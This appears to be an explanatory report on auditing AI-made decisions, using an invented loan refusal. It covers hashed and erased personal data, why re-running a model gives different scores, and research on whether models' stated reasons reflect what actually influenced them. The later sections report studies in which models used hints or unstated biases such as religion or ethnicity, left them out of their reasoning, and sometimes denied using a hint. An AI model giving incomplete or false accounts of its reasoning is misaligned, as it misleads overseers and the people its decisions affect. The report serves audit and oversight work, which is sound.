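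A common solution is to store the personal data separately and put only its hash in the chain. The lender can then delete the data without breaking the chain. Sharif's draft follows this approach and treats hashes of inputs and outputs as a privacy measure.

But a hash alone doesn't make the data anonymous. Suppose an entry contains the SHA-256 hash of a birth date. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates, so an ordinary computer can hash them all in well under a second and see which one matches. A debt ratio in whole percentages from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values. Hashing several facts together makes guessing harder, but someone who already knows most of the applicant's details has only a few left to guess. Equal values also have equal hashes, so hashes of her identity number could link her records in different systems.

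A keyed hash adds a secret key to the calculation, so only the lender, who holds the key, can test guesses. If the lender destroys every copy of the key, nobody can test them any more, but the keyed hashes stay in the chain and it still passes verification. Each applicant needs a separate key, because destroying a shared one would affect everyone's records.

Similarly, the lender can encrypt the applicant's data with a key used only for her data, then destroy the key later to make the data unreadable. This is often called crypto-erasure, but aiAuthZ uses the term for a slightly different process. Its system deletes old encrypted data but keeps hashes of the content, so the chain can still be verified. If those are plain hashes of short pieces of data, someone could still recover the data by guessing.

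The way the lender creates its keys also affects what it can disclose and erase. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's encryption key from a key for the whole batch, which comes from one master secret. An auditor can then receive the keys to three events out of a thousand without being able to read the rest. This design is unsuitable for erasure, however, because the lender can derive a destroyed event key again from the batch key. It would instead need an independent random key for each applicant.

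European data protection authorities have treated these methods cautiously. In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national authorities, classed hashing as pseudonymisation, even when the hash is keyed and the organisation has deleted the key. Hashed data can therefore still be personal data. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French authority, CNIL, accepted that destroying the key can make data practically inaccessible and so come close to the effect of erasure, but it left open whether this is legally equivalent.

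Destroying a key also doesn't affect any copies of the applicant's data in backups, in the model provider's records or in the second log that the lender keeps for reconciliation. Zhao recommends that the second log contain only the fields needed to check the claim. For example, the log needs the case ID and the time of the notice to confirm that an officer reviewed every refusal, but not the applicant's income.

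Erasure also limits what the lender can prove. The lender may still be able to show that it refused an application on a certain date and that an officer confirmed the refusal, but it can no longer show which debts made up the 43%. If the applicant later challenges that figure, neither side can use the log to settle the dispute.

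## Running a past decision again

An applicant who disputes a lender's refusal may ask the lender to run her case again. The request could mean any of three procedures, only one of which uses the model.

| Procedure | What the lender does | Should the result match exactly? | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading back | Opens the stored output | Yes | The record contains this output |
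| Recomputing | Runs the code on the stored breakdown scores | Yes, with the same weights and code | The total follows from the scores |
| Re-run | Sends the stored prompt through the model again | Often it won't | The model can give this score to this prompt |

In the invented loan case, recomputing means adding up the four weighted breakdown scores again and comparing the total, 62, with the threshold of 65. Anyone with the scores and weights can still do this in ten years, whatever has happened to the model. But recomputing uses the recorded 55 for repayment capacity, so only a re-run can test whether the model would give that score again.

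A single re-run is weak evidence of whether a stored score is genuine, because the same model can give different scores to the same prompt. The stored 62 may still be genuine if a re-run gives 66. Many re-runs are more informative. If twenty of them ranged from 77 to 83, the lender should suspect that someone had altered the record, or that the re-runs used a different prompt or model.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of whether models check that a document is current, shows how recomputing scores differs from re-running prompts. The researchers recalculated every score from the models' stored replies, and all of them matched. When they sent earlier prompts to the models again, the scores changed for 7 of GPT-5.5's 1,152 items, 8 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 12 of Claude Opus 4.5's and none of Gemma 4 26B's. Some of the earlier replies came from an older form of the request,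 so chance may not explain every change.

### Why the same prompt can give a different score

The simplest cause of a different result is sampling. At any temperature above zero, two runs can pick different tokens and so produce different reasons and scores. The software's random choices depend on a starting number called a seed. Reusing the seed repeats the choices only if the token probabilities are also the same.

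At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token. This should give the same output every time, but it often doesn't, because the probabilities can change slightly between runs.

The changes come from rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

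*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why the order varies. It reports that a graphics processor gives exactly the same result when it repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers had given, that the variation comes from the processor's parallel cores, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order.

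The main cause is variation in batch size. A service processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for large and small batches. The lender's prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers on a busy afternoon than on a quiet night.

Rounding differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose the model is about to write a score for repayment capacity, and 55 and 63 are almost equally likely. A rounding difference could make it write 63, which would raise the total to 65.2 and secure the loan. A small change in the reason can also affect the scores that come after it.

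To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

A one-line reason might well come out the same every time, but a model that writes a long reasoning trace before the score has many more chances to diverge.

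The lab then rewrote the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model on one processor, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. The lab says it had not put much effort into optimising the improved version.

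A lender that runs its own model can use this remedy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang builds on the lab's work. A different processor or software version can still change the numbers, so the lender has to keep both the same. If it samples at a temperature above zero, it also needs the seed.

### What hosted services allow

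A lender that uses a hosted model can't control which other requests share its batch, and it may not control the temperature either. In tests that Rao and Callison-Burch ran in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna required a temperature of 1.0, and two runs gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 text-criterion pairs. Using a model through an intermediary can reduce control further. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* used three of its models through a service that set the temperature and seed itself and did not report them.

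Even a fixed model version at temperature zero can give different results for the same input. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models on Google's cloud platform judge the same answers ten times. The platform reported the same version of each model throughout. In comparisons of two answers, verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once. Ayyagari did not isolate the causes.

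Gemini's flips largely cancelled out in the totals, so the same models ranked highest in all ten runs. A lender's approval rate could likewise stay steady from day to day while applicants near the threshold got different results on different runs.

### Changed models and changed prompts

By the time someone complains about a decision, the model's name may refer to a different version. Most of Rao and Callison-Burch's requests used undated model names, and they warn that later requests under those names may return different verdicts. The provider running the model can change too. For seven of the nine datasets, a routing service spread their DeepSeek V4.1 Flash requests over 11 providers, which may not all have used the same hardware and software.

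The provider may also withdraw the model. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the platform retired the older one during the study. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, note that developers revise leading models without publishing schedules in advance. If the lender sends the old prompt to a newer model and gets 68, it learns how the newer model scores the case, but not whether the older one would have given 62 again.

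The prompt can change as well. If the lender rebuilds it from the template with today's policy and credit report, the result is a new decision based on new facts. To re-run the original decision, the lender has to send the finished prompt saved in the event log.

Re-running an agent is harder. The lender has to supply the stored reply to each tool call instead of making the call again. If the agent makes a call that it didn't make the first time, there is no stored reply.

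### How much repeated scores vary

A study of exam marking gives an idea of how much numerical scores vary. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam on a 0 to 10 scale. Each model received the question, the official marking rules, the official answer and the candidate's answer. It marked every answer three times at temperature zero, with a different seed each time.

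The agreement figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha values, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last column gives the standard deviation of the three marks for each answer, averaged over the 15 answers.

| Model | Agreement between runs | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.998 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.945 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.877 | 0.39 |

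GPT-5.4 Pro's marks for one answer had a standard deviation of 1.16. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average spread would be 2.5 points for Gemini and 3.9 for GPT. These are rough estimates because there were so few answers and runs, but they suggest a loan score could vary by a few points.

A model may give an answer the same mark every time, but that mark may still be open to dispute. Three answers reached the right conclusion without citing a decisive section of the law, and the marking rules did not cover this case. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points, while two others gave them between 6 and 8. None of the 26 models in the wider study consistently took the strict examiner's view. Running one of them again would not have shown that a qualified examiner might give such an answer almost no marks.

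### The spread in the loan case

Suppose the lender re-runs the loan case many times, and the totals average 62 with a standard deviation of 3 and roughly follow a normal distribution (these figures are invented too). The threshold is then one standard deviation above the average:

z = (65 − 62) / 3 = 1

P(total ≥ 65) = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. About 16% of the runs would reach 65 and approve the loan, although the applicant's file, the policy and the model are the same in every run.

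How much the breakdown scores have to vary for this depends on whether they move together. If all four vary independently with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the total is:

σ × √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.55σ

For the total to have a standard deviation of 3 points, each score would need a standard deviation of about 5.5 points if the scores vary independently, but only 3 if they rise and fall together. They probably move together somewhat when the model writes them all in one output, because each score can influence the next.

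If the lender ran the model only once, it can't know the average total or how much the totals vary between runs. A stored total of 62 could come from a model whose average for this file is 65, in which case half the runs would approve the loan. The record should therefore contain the score that decided the case and the totals from several runs, with their average and standard deviation.

The lender also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for turning several runs into one decision. Otherwise, a loan officer could repeat the run until she got the result she wanted. With a 16% chance of approval on each run, four runs have about an even chance of at least one approval, since 1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50. If the rule is to average ten runs, the average has a standard error of 3 / √10 ≈ 0.95, so it would reach 65 less than once in a thousand times.

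Setting the temperature to zero would probably reduce the spread, but it could also hide how close two answers were. If 55 and 63 are almost equally likely for repayment capacity, the software may pick 55 in all ten runs, and the record would not show that 63 was nearly as probable.

There is no standard number of runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five for published model rankings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older OpenAI models compare each pair of answers 50 times at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. A majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and their order changed at random between runs, so some of the variation came from the order. A lender should test how many runs its own cases need.

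Rerunning a loan decision several times is cheap. Suppose the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the output has 2,000, including any reasoning. At the prices that Rao and Callison-Burch report, one run costs about 1.5 cents with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4.4 cents with GPT-5.6 Terra, so ten runs would cost 15 or 44 cents. But a firm that screens a million job applications of the same length would pay $135,000 for nine extra runs of each, even with the cheaper model.

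The firm could repeat only the cases near its threshold. Rao and Callison-Burch's results for Jev, a decision model, support this. In five passes over a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once. In all of these cases, the average probability was within 0.1 of the threshold.

### The same facts in different words

Re-running an identical prompt doesn't show how much the score depends on the applicant's wording. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested the effect of wording and format with 102 synthetic candidates for 17 occupations. They produced each résumé in five forms: bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text jumbled as if software had extracted it from a document. Automatic checks for altered qualifications and other faults rejected 5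 of the 510 versions.

Chen and Xiao had six small open models score each résumé separately, then used code to compare the scores of two candidates for the same job. They then checked whether the result changed when both résumés appeared in another form. Across 1,000 such checks, it changed between 28.5% and 45.6% of the time, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B gave the stronger candidate the higher score most often, in 78.1% of pairs, but 29.6% of its results still changed.

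The measure counts changes from a tie to a preference as well as reversals. In about a fifth of the original pairs, the candidates were of the same standard, so neither order is wrong. The study has no baseline of repeated runs on unchanged résumés, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the changes. The models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Even so, these rates are high for edits that left the qualifications alone.

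Stability also does not prove quality. A keyword-matching program changed only 4% of its results, but it gave the stronger candidate the higher score in fewer than half of the pairs.

In the loan case, a standard deviation of 3 would measure only the variation between runs on the same text. If the applicant had explained a gap in her employment in different words, the average score might have been different. The lender could estimate this effect by scoring a few reworded versions of her letter and storing the results separately from the repeated runs on the original.

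### What to store when the model cannot be kept

A lender that uses an open model can keep a copy of it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, which is easy to store. Keeping the same software and a suitable processor working for years is harder.

A lender that uses a hosted model should assume that it will lose access to the model and be unable to rerun past decisions. An auditor with a full event log can still recompute the total and check the model's inputs and outputs.

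To measure the spread, the lender has to repeat the run before the provider withdraws the model, preferably on the day of the decision. The lender should store the raw output of every run as well as the average, because the runs may give different reasons for similar scores.

The lender can also prepare for a change of model by keeping a fixed set of past applications and scoring them all with both models while both are available. Suppose the new model's totals are 4 points higher on average (another invented figure). If the new model later gives the applicant's old file a 66, this probably doesn't mean that the old model scored her unusually low. But the average difference may not hold for her file, so the comparison can't establish what the old model would have done.

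Some questions about the refusal, such as whether a different address would have raised the score, require new prompts. The lender has to run these while the model is still available, because the stored outputs cover only earlier prompts.

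## What recorded reasons leave out

When researchers change one detail of a prompt and the model's decision changes too, the model's explanation often omits that detail, though not necessarily to conceal it. In the invented loan case, the applicant's address could lower her total to 62 while the reason field lists only a debt-to-income ratio of 43%.

### How a reason can miss a cause

The score may be fixed before the model writes the reason. This is always true when the schema puts the score first, but it can also happen when the reason comes first. If the file makes a repayment capacity score of 55 almost certain, the model will write 55 after any sensible reason.

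One input can also affect both the stated reason and the score. Suppose a certain address leads the model to rate everything in the file more harshly. The model describes the 43% ratio as a serious concern, and this description helps lower the score. The stated reason is true, since the ratio did affect the score, but it is incomplete because the model might have described the same ratio as manageable if the address had been better regarded.

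Training is another possible cause. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores responses in place of human judges. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes how a reward model can favour responses that appear to follow instructions over those that openly don't, so the language model learns to appear compliant at the expense of explaining itself reliably. Suppose developers want loan assessments to ignore the applicant's neighbourhood. An assessment that cites the neighbourhood gets a low reward, but one that cites only debts may get a high reward even if the neighbourhood influenced it. Training could then teach the model to stop mentioning the neighbourhood while still being influenced by it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes more generally that rewarding plausible-looking reasoning teaches a model to write it, whatever the underlying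 computation.

### The first experiments

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing hints towards a particular answer, such as an opinion attributed to an expert. The hints systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer at all, using ordinary questions rather than prompts designed to mislead, as Turpin and colleagues had. They had a 175-billion-parameter model reason through eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer based on what remained.

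The results depended heavily on the task. On algebra word problems, the model's answers with full reasoning and with no reasoning differed more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time, so the answer was usually determined before the model wrote anything.

In a second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue. One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case, the answer clearly depended on the reasoning.

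Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning helped in hidden ways. Replacing it with rows of dots gave no better accuracy than leaving it out, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Paraphrasing it made little difference, so the model probably wasn't storing information in its choice of words.

Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's, perhaps because the larger model could already answer without it. These models are now very old, and the comparison may not hold for current ones.

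Cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes into it can show only whether the model's answer was fixed before the reasoning was written. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning that came too late to affect an answer may still be accurate, and reasoning that did affect it may still be unfaithful. For example, if the address made the model describe the 43% as alarming, changing that description might well change the score. The reasoning would then pass the test even though it doesn't mention the address.

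### Hints that models used but did not mention

Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before answering, which gave researchers more text to check. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an expert's opinion and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

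According to Young, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed trace was no sign that the model had disclosed the hint. When further training led the models to exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with twelve newer or comparable open models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model gave a different answer without it and switched to the suggested answer with it, which happened 10,276 times. The disclosure rate is then:

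disclosure rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The rate averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation, as two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The results depended heavily on the kind of hint and the method of counting. For the main results, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint. Young also used a second method, which accepted any trace containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

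| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

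The large gap for the professor suggests that many traces mentioned his opinion without giving it as a reason for the answer. An applicant would face the same ambiguity if a trace listed her address among the facts and then discussed only her debts.

These figures don't establish that newer models are more open, although they may be. The version of DeepSeek-R1 that Young tested disclosed 74.8% of hints, almost twice the rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) likewise concludes that the rate depends on how the cue reaches the model. A lender therefore can't apply a published disclosure rate to its own system.

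Some models explicitly deny an influence on their answer as well as leaving it out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models denied that a question contained any hint, even though they used the hint to answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. This is reasonable if faithfulness is a matter of degree. A model might use a hint to choose an approach, then report its working accurately. But the omission would still matter to the loan applicant, who wants to know whether something other than her debts counted against her.

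### Unverbalized bias in hiring, loans and admissions

A loan file is unlikely to contain a planted hint. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences that could occur in ordinary files. It calls such an influence an unverbalized bias if it systematically shifts a model's decisions and the model's reasoning doesn't cite it as a justification. "Bias" here means only a systematic shift, which may or may not be unfair.

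They tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3, with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model decided whether to interview job candidates (1,336 cases), approve loans (2,500) and admit students (1,500), reasoning step by step before each decision. The method works like this:

1. One model reads 30 sample cases and suggests factors that might influence the decision, such as gender or writing style. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
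2. Another model writes two counterfactuals of each case for every factor, one with more of it and one with less. A third model rejects factors whose versions also differ in other ways.
3. The tested model decides the original cases. The researchers drop any factor that it cites in more than 30% of its responses.
4. The tested model decides both versions of each case. A rater model checks whether the reasoning cites the factor whenever the two decisions differ.
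5. Code tests whether the factor made a difference, adding more cases in stages until the result is clear or the cases run out.

The statistical test, McNemar's test, uses only the flipped pairs, those in which one version gets a yes and the other a no. If b pairs favour the version with the factor and c pairs favour the version without it, the test in its simplest form computes:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

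If the factor had no effect, flips in each direction would be about equally common, and χ² would be small. The researchers tested dozens of factors per model, so some would have passed by luck at the usual 5% level. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of factors. With 100 factors, each has to pass at 0.05%.

A factor that passes is an unverbalized bias if the model cites it in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs. A pair counts as citing the factor if either response mentions it, even to dismiss it as irrelevant.

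### One added sentence

In the paper's main example, which is close to the loan case, Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications with identical finances that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved one and rejected the other. Neither response cited religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but the model treated it as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

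Across 2,500 pairs, Claude's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants with a minority religion than for those with a majority religion. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases.

The paper's figures also show that one flipped pair proves little. A difference of 3.7 points means about 93 more pairs flipped in favour of the minority religion than against it. The reported p-value, about one in a million, implies that roughly 350 pairs flipped in total, perhaps 220 one way and 130 the other. The researchers collected one response per version at a temperature of 0.7, so random sampling probably caused many of these flips, possibly including the one in the example. The evidence that religion mattered comes from the imbalance across thousands of cases. Showing that religion affected a particular applicant would take repeated runs on her own file.

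The model can also interpret the same fact differently. In one loan application, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude called the income inconsistent with his job and raised the possibility of fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called the income strong and approved the loan when the application described him as African American. A reviewer who saw only the record of the refusal would find a plausible concern about income and have no reason to suspect that ethnicity played a part.

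### Size and direction of the effects

The table shows the unverbalized biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found. Some models have several results for one factor because the method tested different ways of signalling it.

| Task | Group or trait favoured | Models | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Candidates with names or other details associated with Black people | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
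| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Applicants with fluent English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Applicants with a formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

All the gender effects favoured women, and all the ethnic effects favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this. All the candidates in the hiring task were applying for software engineering jobs, so the direction of the effects might differ for nurses or managers.

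Effects of this size are small for any one person, but an advantage of 3 points changes about 30 decisions in every 1,000. They are also small compared with the effects of factors that the models discussed openly. In one test, moving a job candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the interview rate by 20 points, and the model always cited the location. Models evidently report many of the factors that influence them. For two related models on the loan task, about 97% of the factors with a significant effect exceeded the 30% citation threshold.

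Models may be more likely to report a factor that seems relevant to the job. In a follow-up test, good English raised interview rates by 21.5 points and the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning, but in the loan task three models favoured good English and seldom mentioned it. Young's results don't fit this explanation well, because the models there were most likely to disclose answers that came from unauthorised access.

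### How strong the evidence is

The loan and admissions files are synthetic, though derived from public datasets, and the models date from 2025. Newer models might favour different groups or none. The study is good evidence that a model's reasoning can omit an influence on its decision, but weaker evidence about which influences a lender would find in its own system today.

Another concern is that a model wrote the counterfactuals. The quality check rejected 42% of the proposed factors, but some faulty pairs still got through. In one pair meant to differ only in how formal the tone was, the casual applicant wants a holiday to relax and have a good time, while the formal one also wants to create memories with his family. This is a difference in content, although a lender might reasonably ignore it too. It is easier to change a name or pronoun without changing anything else.

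The rater that looked for citations agreed with human judgments on 84 of 100 test responses. In most of its errors, it reported citations that the human readers didn't find, so it probably removed some real unstated biases from the results. In a separate check, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain applicants. The method found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 that it was told to state.

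Of the 52 effects, 17 have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict the claim that they are significant. The intervals are probably too wide because the method used to calculate them treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants rather than as pairs. The published interval for the religion effect is 0.4 to 7.0 points, while one calculated from the effect and its p-value would be roughly 2.2 to 5.2 points. The reported effects are therefore probably better established than the intervals suggest, though their exact sizes remain uncertain.

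The 30% threshold makes omissions look rarer than they are for individual applicants. If a model cited the address in 35% of flipped pairs, the method would not count the address as unverbalized, even though the reasoning in the other 65% would leave it out. A citation in either response in a pair is enough, so the model might mention the address only when it approves. The method also can't find factors that nobody tested.

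### Is a reasoning trace a better record?

A lender might store the model's full reasoning trace instead of relying on a short reason field. Young's study gives some support for this, since a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it in their answers. The models may instead have kept their answers short because each question asked for one option out of four. Either way, anyone who saw only the final answers would have missed most mentions of the hint. A reason field is more like those answers than the traces, so a lender that can obtain the full trace has good reason to keep it.

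What a model writes in a compulsory field may also depend on wording that has nothing to do with the facts. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible task and made them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 with every tool call. One tool was described as restoring the system to a neutral state but did nothing for the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none of them completed the task. This evidence is indirect, because the models were reporting on their own state rather than giving reasons for a decision. Still, it suggests that a lender should check whether rewording its template changes the stated reasons while the scores stay the same.

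But longer reasoning can still leave out factors that affected a decision. The reasoning that omitted religion in the loan experiment was a step-by-step assessment, far longer than a typical reason field. Arcuschin and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built on the same base. On the loan task, each had three unverbalized biases, and both cited about 97% of the factors that affected them. An earlier study by Chua and Evans had found that reasoning models disclosed planted cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that a planted cue is easier for a model to recognise and describe than a preference it acquired in training. They compared only one pair of models, so it is still unclear whether reasoning models generally disclose such preferences more often than ordinary models do.

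A trace is probably most reliable for work that the model can't do without writing it down. A model may need to list and add up the payments on a dozen loans to calculate a debt ratio, and an error in the trace would carry through to the result, as it did in the television example. But a model can mark someone down slightly for her address without writing anything about it.

Models also differ in how often their traces mention sensitive facts. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related factor in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. In loan cases, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and added that it was irrelevant to the decision. Such a remark shows that the model registered the background, but doesn't show whether the background affected the decision.

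Newer models won't necessarily write more informative traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking the model afterwards what would have changed its decision is not a dependable substitute. Mayne and colleagues (2025) found that models are poor at identifying such changes.

If the applicant's address appears in the trace, the auditor has a good reason to test whether it affected the score, but she has to run that test even when the trace omits it.

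## How much a recorded reason tells its reader

A reason that leaves out one influence can still be right about others. If the loan model scores applicants lower for high debt ratios, the reason "Debt-to-income ratio of 43%" helps a reader predict how it would treat the next applicant, even if the address also affected the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reasons help readers make such predictions.

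### Guessing the decision on a similar case

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful reason should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. Their test works like this:

1. A model decides a case and explains its decision. The prompt asks for the answer first in some cases and the explanation first in others, at random.
2. The researchers take a similar case from the same dataset, which differs from the original in no more than two facts.
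3. A second model, the predictor, reads the original case, the decision and the similar case, but not the reason. It guesses how the first model will decide the similar case.
4. The predictor reads the reason as well and guesses again.
5. The first model decides the similar case, which shows whether the guesses were right.

The predictor knows the original decision both times, so the reason gets credit only for what it adds. The measure is called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG. If A is the share of correct guesses, then:

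NSG = (A with the reason − A without it) / (1 − A without it)

Suppose predictors guess correctly 70% of the time without the reasons and 79% with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the reasons removed 30% of the errors. The gain would be 1 if the reasons removed all the errors, 0 if they made no difference, and negative if they made the guesses worse.

In the invented loan case, a second applicant might have the same file except for a debt ratio of 35% and less time in her job. An observer who knows only that the model refused the first applicant can't tell which difference will matter more. If the observer has also read the sentence about the ratio, he will probably guess that the model will approve the second applicant.

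Mayne and colleagues had 18 models decide every case in 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, and five predictors guessed the models' decisions. In six datasets, the models predicted heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, an employee's departure, a person's income bracket or a bank customer's response to a marketing campaign. In the seventh, Moral Machines, they chose who should die when a self-driving car's brakes fail.

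For the six prediction tasks, both cases in each pair came from the data. Earlier tests often changed one fact at a time, which can produce unlikely cases, such as an executive earning less than $3,000 a month.

### What the reasons added

Every model's reasons improved the predictors' guesses on average. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

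| Model | Correct without the reason | Correct with the reason | Normalized gain | Reasons that misled all five predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

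Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones, but the results don't suggest that better models would give much more informative reasons. The smallest models gave the least informative reasons, and beyond a modest size there was no clear trend.

The predictors' own weaknesses account for part of the gain. They tended to predict that any change in the facts would change the decision. When the decision stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the reason, depending on the predictor, and 12% to 20% with it. Stronger predictors also gained less from the reasons. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of about 23%, while Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, or 34%. A very capable reader might therefore learn less from the reasons than these predictors did on average.

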